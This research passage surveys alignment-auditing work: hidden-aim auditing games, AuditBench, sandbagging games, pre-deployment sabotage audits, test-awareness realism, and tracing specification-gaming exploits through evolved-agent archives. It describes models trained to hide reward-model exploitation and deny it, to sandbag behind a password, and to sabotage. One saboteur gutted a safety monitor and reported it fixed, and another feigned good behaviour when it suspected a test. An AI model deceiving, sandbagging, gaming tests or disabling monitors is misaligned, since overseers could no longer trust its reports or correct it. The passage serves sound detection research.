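Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced the auditing game, in which one team plants a hidden aim in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. The aim they planted was a kind of gaming, in which a model scores well by catering to systematic errors that reward models can make when predicting how people would rate an answer.

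*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and repeats it on an open model. The model first learned of 52 reward model errors from invented documents, which claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to answers that end with a film recommendation. Marks and colleagues then trained it to exploit most of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. The replicated model also exploited the few errors left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general.

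*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original auditing game found the hidden aim. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were among the teams' techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes successful identifications to inspecting active features. Behaviour gave a weaker signal. User sampling revealed something about the errors in 1.2% of samples, and completing a third-person text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%.

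Both of these methods failed almost completely on the replicated model, so they may depend on small details of the concealment training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did find an SAE feature that was active whenever the model exploited an error, such as by adding needless decimal places or urging the user to vote. The feature was also active on the invented documents. But it responded to chemistry and to machine learning in general too, and the researchers already knew the secret when they picked it out. They did not run a blind audit, so they could not tell whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know the secret.

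Anthropic built AI agents to play auditing games partly because people cannot play the same game twice. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent chat, interpretability tools and a search over the training data. It won only 13% of the time, and one weakness was that it tended to fix on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. In one run, the agent guessed from an interpretability tool's output that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

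Interpretability and search over the training data were the most important tools. Search may have been unusually powerful here because the training data contained documents that explained the errors in plain English. When a model learns to hardcode answers through reinforcement learning, the training record contains only sampled programs and their rewards. Bricken and colleagues also developed their agents on the same game they tested them on, so the 42% may be too high for a new model.

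### Fifty-six models and one investigator

*AuditBench* uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B instead of a single planted model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, two of which are close to specification gaming. One is hardcoding test cases for impossible problems and presenting the result as a full solution. The other is writing reward functions with loopholes that a system could use to reward itself. The remaining behaviours include flattery and a preference for Russia's interests.

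The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that describe it or with conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained each model to deny the behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning on examples of good denials or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalised confessions (answers that state the hidden behaviour).

The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens during an investigation and then had to name ten possible behaviours. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The auditor did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

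| Tool added to ordinary chat | Evidence comes from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Behaviour | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | Behaviour | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | Behaviour | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | Behaviour | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Behaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | Internal activity | 22.3% |

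The three best tools use a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the second model, they were no better than ordinary chat. The best tool, text completion, succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models that had learned from documents. Those models had learned their behaviour as plain text, so it makes sense that completing plain text revealed it. In those cases the auditor was partly recovering the training data from the model's behaviour, without access to the data itself.

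White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models trained on documents and on examples of denials, but lowered it by about 3.5 points on the KTO models. The KTO models trained on conversations were the hardest targets. Nine of the 12 tools did worse on them than ordinary chat, and none did better by more than 2.1 points.

These rates do not measure false alarms. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, and the agent must always name ten behaviours, so an auditor would not be penalised for suspecting every model of everything. For the same reason, the 58.0% rate is not meaningfully comparable with the fix rates in *ASMR-Bench*.

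### Why a good tool may not help

Several tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but gave the agent little help. Sometimes the agent ignored them. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent could prefill answers, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools misled the agent. Agents that read summaries of test conversations questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agent followed up on these false confessions.

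A third difficulty is that auditors who can read relevant features from the weights still have to think of the right explanation. In the case of hardcoded tests, the SAE tool returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the answer. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether the model hardcoded tests. A reviewer of node 114's edit in *Darwin Gödel Machine* has the same problem, even though the relevant lines are in plain view.

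When the agent made the connection, it usually checked it against the model's behaviour. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation but not of other regulation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight when it used SAE features about AI governance to guide its questions. Activation oracles raised this to 14, but prefilling with generated prompts reached 15 without access to the model's internals.

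Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used a small model as their investigator and expect the gap between tools and agents to narrow as agents improve. A stronger auditor might get much more from the same features, so the low white-box results could be out of date.

### How planting changes what auditors can read

The differences between model types in *AuditBench* raise the possibility that white-box audits succeed because of how researchers plant the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tested this on 61 small models. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that versions of a habit showed up about equally often, then tried to identify the habit from activations on unrelated prompts.

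Activation oracles succeeded 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers mixed the habit into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. They also trained 96 more models to imitate the first ones. The imitators showed the habit about as often, but the oracles identified it in them only 16.3% of the time.

The strongest results generally came from comparing a model's activations with those of a reference model, usually the version from before the aim was planted. A developer auditing its own reinforcement learning run may have such a version if it saved a checkpoint, but an outside auditor may not. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses a panel of other models as the reference and looks for activity that the panel cannot account for. In tests with three planted aims, including promoting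 a fictional dessert, this method isolated features that were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on relevant text as on control text. Suppressing them removed the behaviour entirely.

By design, none of the models in the panel shared those aims. If every model in a panel had learned to hardcode tests, the habit might not stand out. The experiment with 61 models included no habits that are forms of gaming, and reinforcement learning against tests could leave different traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures interpretability tools by how much they help an AI agent, leaves open whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to naturally occurring ones.

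### False alarms and further training

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations ran a game that did include innocent models. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. Sandbagging makes a score too low, whereas specification gaming makes it too high, but in both cases the auditor has to work out that the score does not reflect the model's real ability.

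The more effective sandbagger, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one unless a password appeared in its input. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. Two of the three benign models had harmless oddities to distract the auditors, such as too many double negatives or sudden changes of language. The third, Yew, was a plain copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra layers that did nothing.

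A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the audit, mainly reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three benign models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not benign. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because a genuinely weaker model makes the same ones. Yew seemed suspicious because the auditors expected a large model to do better.

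A probe for deception had pointed to Cedar from the start, but the auditors did not trust it enough to act on it, partly because the double negatives triggered it in other models. If they had trusted the probe more, they would have done somewhat better, and the success would have come from the weights.

In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could train the models. They trained a suspect model on a single correct solution from a stronger model and watched for a jump in the suspect model's score. This method exposed Cedar. The auditors ran out of time before trying it on Oak, but in a later test it raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points.

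Benign models also improved after training. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. Nearly every model reached almost 100% on noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model only had to memorise one winning game. In the end, the auditors classified two of the five models correctly. They caught only one sandbagger, as in the first phase, because they had talked themselves out of suspecting Oak, but false alarms fell from all three benign models to two.

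Five models are too few to estimate a rate, and the team that planted the sandbagging was trying to win. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about the study, adds that the sandbaggers were probably not different enough from benign models that had never shown their full ability. The false alarms are still worth comparing with those in code audits, because an odd habit misled the auditors much as an odd but harmless line misleads a code reviewer. The auditors could not look inside Yew to see that its extra layers were empty, and the rules forbade them to work out which original model each one came from.

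White-box evidence was just as prone to this problem. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found SAE features in the sandbagging models that seemed to concern errors and hedging. But in the original, unmodified Llama model, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for evidence of sandbagging.

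Auditors would also need to adapt further training to catch gaming. Further training reveals a sandbagging model because the model's score goes up. A model that games its tests already scores high, so auditors would have to look for a change in its score on held-out tests instead.

### Three saboteurs and two hours

The most successful of these audits took far less time. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two benign ones. An automated agent, Petri, produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who reviews such results in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models.

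He classified all five models correctly. Coin-flip guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

On its own, the agent found only one of the three sabotaging models. It almost always flagged the sabotage when scoring and summarizing individual conversations, but its overall report left out the incriminating examples for the other two models, whose average scores were no higher than those of the benign models. All five models misbehaved in minor, erratic ways, so averaging hid the few clear cases of sabotage. The researcher found those cases by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This sabotage was easiest to see in individual transcripts, unlike the LiveMath shortcut, which may show up only across many.

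This success came from examining the model's behaviour. In one conversation, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It rewrote the monitor's detection functions to return empty lists and reported that the service was fixed. Although the audit was of trained weights, the auditor could see this exploit by reading code, as easily as a hardcoded table, and did not need to look inside the model.

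The three saboteurs were easier to detect in one important way, because nobody had trained them to hide. But the comparison was harder than usual, because the benign models misbehaved more than the released version of Sonnet 4.5. Compared with that version, all three saboteurs would have been identifiable from their average scores alone.

### When the model notices the test

An audit that relies on behaviour can fail if the model recognises the audit. One saboteur model received an unauthorised request to release another AI model. It refused, reasoning that the request might be a test and that refusing could then earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal could have mistaken it for good behaviour.

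Automated audits have been easy to tell apart from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit run with Petri and one from real use of a coding agent, and measured how often it picked the audit as the real one. This realism win rate would be about 50% if the judge could not tell them apart. It was 4.6% in five scenarios designed to tempt a model into gaming an impossible test.

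The researchers then gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to build its scenarios from. The average rose to 32.8%, though the judge could still usually tell. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the same materials left the rate near zero because the situation was implausible. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the materials raised it to 19.3%.

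More realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 gamed the tests. That could mean the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, or that the audits were still not convincing enough. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models may change their behaviour only when they are nearly certain.

Readable text has its clearest advantage over weights when a system might behave differently under test. The 2,900-line table of answers in *SpecBench* stays in the file whether or not anyone is running a test. A scaffold that behaved well only under test would need an instruction to do so, and a reviewer could look for it. But the advantage covers only exploits in the text, and the frozen model inside an evolved agent may recognise a test as readily as any other model.

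White-box tools could in principle give auditors of weights something similar, because a model's activations may reveal an aim even when its answers do not. The low success rates on the harder models in *AuditBench* suggest that auditors cannot yet rely on these tools.

### Questioning a copy

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (October 2026), Prasanna, Tay and Westover tried to audit models that conceal their aims by questioning a second model trained to imitate them. They recorded how the *AuditBench* models that had learned from documents answered ordinary requests, then trained the original Llama model to imitate those answers, including the probabilities of the most likely words. The idea is that this student model may learn the hidden behaviour faster than the habit of denying it.

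It worked well on models that had learned from examples to deny their behaviour. When asked directly about a hidden goal, these models confessed 22% of the time and their students 65%. With a milder prompt that encouraged honesty, the rates were 7% and 40%. The student rates are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of many checkpoints. However, the same procedure with an innocent teacher produced almost no confessions for 12 of the 14 behaviours. For the other two, the innocent student appeared to confess up to 16.5% of the time, usually by inventing a goal such as keeping users engaged.

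The researchers also gave three random answers to a blind auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not have a list of possible behaviours. It identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour in 78% of attempts with the students and 38% with the original models.

The auditor only reads answers, but this evidence depends on more than the original model's visible behaviour. One hidden behaviour was to grow more excitable over a long conversation. The training answers were all single replies, which cannot show this change, yet more than 80% of the student's answers to the direct question described it. In a separate test, removing every answer that openly displayed the behaviour did not significantly change how often students reported having it. Something about the behaviour passes through text in which neither a person nor a model can see it, so searching that text would not have revealed the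 behaviour.

The method was much weaker against the KTO models, which confessed 0.3% of the time, while their students confessed 7% of the time. Prasanna and colleagues think KTO may have damaged the models' knowledge of their own behaviour, leaving little for a student to confess. That would be a problem for detecting gaming, since a model can learn from rewards to special-case tests without learning a description of what it does. A smaller Llama model also did poorly as a student, confessing 18% of the time. The method worked best when teacher and student started from the same weights, so a developer trying it on a model trained by reinforcement learning should keep a checkpoint from before that training.

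## Tracing an exploit to the change that introduced it

When a developer finds an exploit in one evolved agent, other agents in the archive may have inherited it, and the search may produce it again. The archive stores the agent's ancestors, so the developer can rerun them to look for the modification that introduced the exploit. Node 114 in *Darwin Gödel Machine* was an easy case because the agent had only two modifications behind it and the researchers had written the scorer themselves. Tracing an exploit through a longer history takes a more systematic search and better records.

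### What the archive has to record

*HGM-Dual* (2026), which describes a search over scaffolds for long planning tasks, notes that an editor with only the current code and its scores cannot reliably work out which earlier edit changed the agent's performance.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, May 2026) describes EvoTrace, a dataset built from the logs of four programs that evolve code. The programs logged different things, so the researchers converted the logs to one format and left out any run they could not repeat with its original evaluator. The format includes most of the information needed to trace an exploit.

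| Record | Use in tracing |
|---|---|
| Full source of every program, including rejected ones | Finding when particular lines appeared, left and returned |
| Links from each child to its parent or parents | Reconstructing the lineage |
| The prompt behind each change, with any examples in it | Repeating the change, and finding code that came from a program other than the parent |
| The version of every model involved | Running ancestors under the original conditions |
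| Scores, outputs and errors for each task | Seeing which tasks a change affected |
| The evaluator's code, version and settings | Telling a change in the agent from a change in the test |

Some systems also record what each change is supposed to do. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the agent that edits the scaffold predicts which tasks each edit will fix and which it may break, and the program keeps or reverts the edit based on the next round's results. The agent cannot alter the evaluator, the logs or the model settings, so it cannot raise the score by tampering with them.

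An edit can do what its author predicted and still contain an exploit. *HarnessX* (2026) reports such a case from a search on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require looking things up. In round 10, the search accepted an edit that combined a new tool, a prompt change and new settings. The edit was predicted to improve retrieval, and accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.6%. From the score history alone, this would have looked like an ordinary improvement. Records of the individual runs, examined a round later, showed that the tool did improve retrieval on most of the newly solved tasks, but that on the others the agent had passed by exploiting regularities in the answer format that the evaluator accepted. In round 12, the system restricted the tool to tasks where a second retrieval method could check the answer.

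### The tracing procedure

Methods from software development and laboratory evolution carry over to an archive of agents. Software developers often find the source of a bug by bisection. They test a version halfway through the project's history, then repeat the search in the half where the bug must have entered. Biologists who evolve microbes in the laboratory follow lines of descent and freeze samples along the way, so they can later restart evolution from an ancestor and see whether a trait appears again.

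1. **Confirm the exploit.** Run the gaming agent again, preferably also with an evaluator on which the exploit fails, and write a check that recognises this particular exploit.
2. **Walk the lineage.** List the ancestors back to the seed, with the modification between each parent and child.
3. **Test the ancestors.** Run them with the same tasks, model and evaluator, and look for a parent that does not game whose child does. If the seed games too, the search did not introduce the exploit.
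4. **Remove the suspect change from the descendant.** Keep all the later modifications. If the gaming stops, the final agent needs this change in order to game.
5. **Insert the suspect lines into the parent.** Leave out the rest of the modification. If the parent starts to game, those lines are enough.
6. **Rerun from the parent.** Give the frozen model the original prompt several times and count how many of the new children game.

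Steps 4 and 5 test what the change does, and step 6 tests how easily the search finds it. If eight of ten new children game the evaluator, deleting the exploit will not protect the next search, and the developer should fix the evaluator or the prompt. If none do, the exploit may have been a rare accident. But ten runs are too few to be sure, because an exploit that appears in 26% of children would be absent from all ten about 5% of the time.

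### How many runs it takes

One run is enough to test an ancestor if the exploit appears every time. If the agent games in only 20% of runs, the chance of seeing no gaming in n runs is 0.8ⁿ, which is 5.5% for 13 runs and 4.4% for 14. An auditor therefore needs 14 runs for at least a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once.

If the lineage has 64 modifications, bisection halves the candidates with each test and leaves one after six tests, or 84 runs. Testing the agent after every modification would take 896 runs.

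The saving comes with a risk of identifying the wrong modification, because if a test misses the exploit in a gaming ancestor, the search moves on to later modifications. If the first modification introduced the exploit, all six tests examine gaming ancestors, and the chance that at least one test misses is 1 − 0.956⁶, or about 24%. If the last modification introduced it, every ancestor is clean and no test can miss. The average over all 64 positions is about 12%. Using 22 runs per test, or 132 in total, reduces the worst case to about 4%. The removal step can also help catch an error, because removing the wrong modification leaves the gaming in place.

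These figures assume that clean ancestors never trigger the check. If the frozen model games in 2% of runs whatever its scaffold, and the check counts any kind of gaming, a clean ancestor will fail a 14-run test about 25% of the time. The developer then has to compare rates of gaming, which takes many more runs.

Estimating in advance which changes are most likely to be responsible can reduce the number of tests. *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes a method that splits the history by probability instead of by the number of changes, based on how far back the causes of earlier bugs lay. For one bug in the GCC compiler, with 172,573 candidate changes, the method needed 10 tests, compared with 18 for ordinary bisection. In an archive, a developer could give more weight to modifications that raised the score sharply, although the exploit in *HarnessX* came with a fairly modest gain.

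Reading changes instead of running them would take even less work. In *Time Travel*, Wang and Hong (2025) had a language model read the code changes during bisection and judge each version good or bad. They counted a search as successful only if every judgement in it was correct. An OpenAI model succeeded in 23 of 31 searches, and a model they trained for the task succeeded in 25. All eight of the OpenAI model's failures were in searches for changes to error handling or to safeguards at program launch. Wang and Hong suggest that such edits are hard to notice because they often have no related changes elsewhere in the code. The edit that removed node 114's markers was also small and isolated, so running the ancestors is probably safer.

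### Short lineages and returning code

Real lineages may be short enough to make bisection unnecessary. EvoTrace contains 121 runs and 10,672 different programs for 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run lasted 100 rounds, but most branches did not lead to the final best program. That program had a median lineage depth of six on the mathematics tasks and four on the programming tasks. Testing every ancestor of a program with six modifications takes 84 runs, the same as bisecting a lineage of 64. Searches that run for thousands of rounds may produce longer lineages.

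Testing every ancestor also avoids bisection's assumption, stated formally by Wang and Hong, that every version before some change k is good and every version from k onward is bad. An exploit that disappears from the code and later returns violates this assumption.

Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during a search restored lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically five rounds earlier. According to their appendix, this count includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as trivial changes such as comments, although they describe the restored lines as exact copies. In one run, the setting "cooling_rate = 0.99992" disappeared, returned a few rounds later, then disappeared and returned again. The share of restored lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

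Bisection can miss the change that introduced an exploit if the exploit was later removed and restored. For example, modification 10 might add an exploit, modification 20 delete it and modification 50 restore it. The developer tests the agent after modification 32 and finds no gaming, so the search discards the first half of the history. Later tests lead to modification 50. Removing that modification stops the final agent from gaming, but the exploit first appeared 40 modifications earlier. Agents that branched off between modifications 10 and 20 may still have it, and the developer has no reason to check them.

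The archive holds the full source of every program, so an auditor could find modification 10 by searching for the suspect lines, without running any programs. The search would fail if the exploit reappeared in different code.

Pelleriti and colleagues also had a language model label every modification with one or more of nine types, such as bug fix, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) or tuning a number. To check the labels, the first author labelled 200 modifications without seeing the model's answers. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.77 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The labels are good enough to help sort thousands of changes, but none of the nine types covers specification gaming.

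About two-thirds of the modifications had more than one label, so a developer who finds the modification that introduced an exploit may still have to work out which part of it was responsible. Results for individual tasks can help. In *DynaHarness* (2026), which evolves the software around a robot's model, one round combined two changes. One raised success on a microwave task from 0% to 25%. The other applied a method for reaching into microwaves to every similar surface, including a flat stove top, and five groups of tasks lost 79 successes between them. Other groups changed by at most one success, so the researchers could keep the first change and revert the second. If they had looked only at the round's total score, they would have kept or rejected both.

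Held-out tests can help auditors find when an exploit was introduced, even before anyone has identified it. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs from 30 runs on contest problems, using the contest site's private tests. In nine runs, the public score had risen while the private score fell. On one problem, the private score rose by 1,606 rating points with the search program OpenEvolve and fell by 1,610 with another, ShinkaEvolve. Such a fall may only mean that the program overfitted the public tests, which is at most a loose form of gaming. Still, the first modification where the two scores diverge is a good place to start reading the code.

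### What happens when the step is repeated

Pelleriti and colleagues built a second tool, EvoReplay, that can rerun or alter any step in these histories. They chose 36 steps at which a search had found a new best program and gave a model each step's original prompt ten more times. Nearly all the new programs ran, but they were almost never identical to the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's.

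A developer who repeats the step that produced an exploit should look for the same behaviour, because the same lines will rarely reappear. The 36 cases were score improvements, honest or not, so they do not establish how often exploits in particular recur.

Repeating steps without selection can also separate what the model tends to write from what the evaluator rewards. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) evolved the prompts of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay. They replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that used rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts. In a market that charged for every token of output but did not penalise wrong answers, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving prompt descended from the same original prompt.

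The family tree shows that some prompts spread, but it does not explain why. The researchers therefore ran a version in which they removed agents and chose parents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, possibly by chance, so rewriting alone did not explain why the agents had become worse. The same control would work for an exploit. If gaming becomes more common even when parents are chosen at random, the rewriting model is adding it without selection by score.

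### Changes that game only together

Sometimes no single modification is responsible. For example, modification 12 might let an agent open any file in its folder, and modification 40 might tell it to consult earlier results before answering. With both, the agent would find saved answers and copy them, as the agents in Wahi's early experiments did. Bisection would point to modification 40, which reads like sensible advice.

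The developer can test for this by running the agent with neither modification, with each one alone and with both. If g is the rate of gaming in each case, the interaction between changes A and B is

I = g(A and B) − g(A) − g(B) + g(neither).

If the agent games the specification in 20% of runs with both modifications and never otherwise, the interaction effect is 20 percentage points. Removing either modification stops the gaming, so a developer who tested only one of them might think it was the whole cause.

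Testing all 39 earlier modifications to find the one that combines with modification 40 to cause gaming would take 546 runs. A second bisection takes at most six tests, or 84 runs. The developer adds modification 40 to earlier or later ancestors until they find the first one in which it causes gaming. This works only if modification 40 can still be applied to the older code.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested the component changes of evolved agents separately and in combination. They studied performance, not gaming, and found that a change's benefit could differ when other changes were present. All 16 evolved agents they examined had gained some tasks and lost others, so a single overall score can hide changes that work against each other.

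In *HarnessX*, the search added one reminder after another to a telephone company's customer service agent over five rounds. Compliance with the company's rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. A sixth reminder brought it down to 80.7%. Bisecting the large drop would identify the sixth reminder as the cause, but the conflict depended on the earlier ones, and the system recovered by replacing the whole set. The acceptance rule had missed the earlier decline because it checked only whether each task succeeded at least once in two attempts.

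### Merged parents and moving evaluators

Some searches, including ShinkaEvolve, can combine two parents into one child, so the history branches as the developer works backwards. If only one parent has the exploit, the developer follows that branch. If neither has it, the merge may have combined two changes that produce it only together. If both have it, they may have inherited it from a common ancestor, or the search may have found it twice.

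Code can also come from a program that is not a parent. Search systems often include other successful programs in the prompt as examples, and the model may copy from them. EvoTrace keeps these examples, so a developer could search them for the suspect lines.

A change of evaluator can turn harmless code into an exploit. Suppose modification 5 makes an agent list several possible answers, and in round 30 the developers install a new evaluator that accepts any list containing the right one. Scores jump in round 30, although no new modification to the agent explains it. When the developers rerun the agent's earlier versions with the new evaluator, they trace the exploit to modification 5. With the old evaluator, they find no gaming in any version. They need both results to see that the new evaluator is at fault.

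An agent may even change the evaluator. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day search that proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven. The final agent contained a patch for one task's scoring script, which had crashed on every test case whenever a single one failed. The repair was legitimate, but scores on that task before and after the patch are not directly comparable.

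The same search shows that changes in an agent's gaming rate are hard to trace. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and counted it as gaming when a speedup measured in isolation did not carry over to real training. The original agent gamed in 55% of 38 cases, the agent after five accepted rewrites in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. They did not identify which rewrites were responsible for the decline.

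Reliably distinguishing a 55% rate from a 39% rate takes about 150 independent runs of each version. Even if a single rewrite caused the entire first drop, from 55% to 39%, finding it among the five candidates by bisection would take up to three tests, or about 450 runs. The further drop to 32% is a difference of only three of the 38 cases and could easily be chance.

The final agent had a rule meant to stop it from choosing a program with a lucky high score. Srikanth and colleagues applied the rule to stored runs and found that it had never changed which program the agent chose. Someone who only read the code might have wrongly concluded that the rule reduced gaming.

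### Changes that are hard to undo

Deleting the lines a change added does not always undo its effects. If a change sets a time limit to 60 seconds, nobody can restore the old limit without a record that it was 30. Deletion may also fail to undo changes that write files, register tools or insert a step into an ordered sequence.

In *EVOUNDO*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write changes to an agent's scaffold for 600 tasks, along with instructions for undoing them. Of the 478 changes that improved the agent, 197 had undo instructions that failed a test of restoring the earlier state from a range of starting points. Most of these changes could be reversed, but the model had too few undo operations. When the researchers added operations for files, ordered sequences and other resources, the model produced working instructions for 180 of the 197.

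Where stored copies of the affected parts were available, they did better than EvoUndo in tests of undoing one change while keeping others. When the changes affected different parts of the scaffold, stored copies worked in all 300 cases and EvoUndo in 243. When the changes affected the same part, the figures were 159 and 131.

If an archive keeps complete copies, auditors can restore an old ancestor, but removing one modification from the middle of a lineage may fail if later ones build on it. Inserting the suspect lines into the parent avoids this problem because the parent doesn't contain the later modifications. None of these methods can reverse effects outside the scaffold, such as a message the agent has already sent.

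### Marks that survive rewriting

A developer may also need to trace an agent whose archive is missing, perhaps because someone copied the agent and kept evolving it elsewhere. In *What Survives Self-Evolution* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested whether hidden marks could still identify such a copy after it had been rewritten by search programs that were given no information about the marks.

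Existing watermarks did poorly. One placed in the wording of the prompt did not survive in any of 12 copies evolved with GEPA, because GEPA rewrote the whole prompt. Another scheme, AgentMark, survived in five of 12, and in nine when the researchers moved its code into a single file.

Li and colleagues then hid a mark in a useful part of their agent, a table of likely places to find household objects. Where two places were almost equally likely, a secret key decided which came first. Anyone with the key could recognise the pattern by watching where the agent looked. The mark was still detectable in 62 of 76 copies in which the search had rewritten the file containing the table.

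Survival depended mostly on which model did the rewriting. Llama 3.3 70B preserved 99.9% of the secret order in each rewrite, while gpt-oss-120b preserved only 0.2%. gpt-oss-120b tended to copy a few rows and add a comment saying the rest was unchanged, and GEPA saved this shortened version as the new file. Qwen3.6 often deleted tables that looked arbitrary, but a comment explaining where the data came from reduced its losses of one hard-to-read table from 52.5% to 23.3%. If models treat exploits the same way, an exploit with a plausible explanation could survive more rewrites than one without an explanation.

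A mark can show that an agent descends from a particular scaffold, but not which later modification made it game the specification. A missing mark proves little, because someone who knows the scheme can shuffle the table's tied entries without measurably reducing performance. Asking Qwen3.6 for more general code also removed the table in 75% to 100% of rewrites. Components deliberately planted in an agent can also persist through many rounds of self-modification.

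### Checkpoints as the counterpart in training

Developers who train a model can use saved checkpoints much as they would use ancestors. DeepSeek-AI's training of R1-Zero took 10,400 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a developer could bisect the 104 checkpoints in seven tests. For a behaviour that appears in 20% of runs, those tests would take 98 runs in total. This would narrow the search to 100 steps, during which the model wrote 51,200 scored answers. If the developer kept those answers, searching them might reveal the first ones that used the exploit and earned a reward.

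An exploit may be harder to date in trained weights than in an evolved agent, because a tendency to game can grow gradually. A checkpoint that games in 1% of runs will show no gaming in a 14-run test about 87% of the time, so the apparent starting point depends on how many times the developer tests each checkpoint.

No single readable change accounts for the behaviour either. Subtracting the whole weight change between two checkpoints from the final weights would also disturb whatever else the model learned between them. To test whether particular answers caused the gaming, the developer would have to return to the earlier checkpoint and train again without rewarding those answers. This corresponds to steps 4 and 6 for an archive, but requires a training run each time. A developer who finds the responsible modification in an archive can also search every other agent for the same lines, whereas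 a stretch of training leaves no such text to search for in other models.

When a system changes both text and weights, as *Evo²* does, a developer needs the history of both. In one *HarnessX* experiment, each round could edit the scaffold and also train the model on runs from several recent scaffold versions. To find out whether training had carried an exploit from a scaffold into the weights, a developer would need the scaffold and checkpoint from every round, and would have to run the current weights with a scaffold from before the exploit appeared.

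## How to run a matched comparison

The best auditor in *ASMR-Bench* corrected the planted flaw with its first proposed fix in 42% of the altered codebases. The investigator in *AuditBench* identified a trained model's hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool. The two benchmarks have almost nothing in common, so these figures are not evidence that weights are about as easy to audit as code.

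The flaws in *ASMR-Bench* change the results of research code, while most of the behaviours in *AuditBench* are traits such as flattery. In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, a post about *ASMR-Bench*, Redwood Research reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best code auditor and that people assisted by language models did slightly worse. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues used the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, allowed it ten guesses at each behaviour, and never gave it a clean model to audit.

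The choice of behaviours also affects the average. With chat alone, the *AuditBench* investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Leaving out animal welfare would lower the average from 35.5% to about 31%.

### One model, one evaluator, three arms

A fair experiment would start from one base model, one set of tasks and one evaluator with known loopholes. One arm would search for a better prompt and another for better scaffold code, both with the base model frozen. The third would train the weights and keep the prompt and scaffold fixed.

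All three arms need the same tools and file permissions. Wahi points out that an edit giving an agent access to files is more than a small text change if it mainly exposes an answer key. The arms also use feedback differently, since a prompt search like GEPA can use error messages while GRPO uses only the reward. Running some prompt searches with scores alone would show how much the extra information matters.

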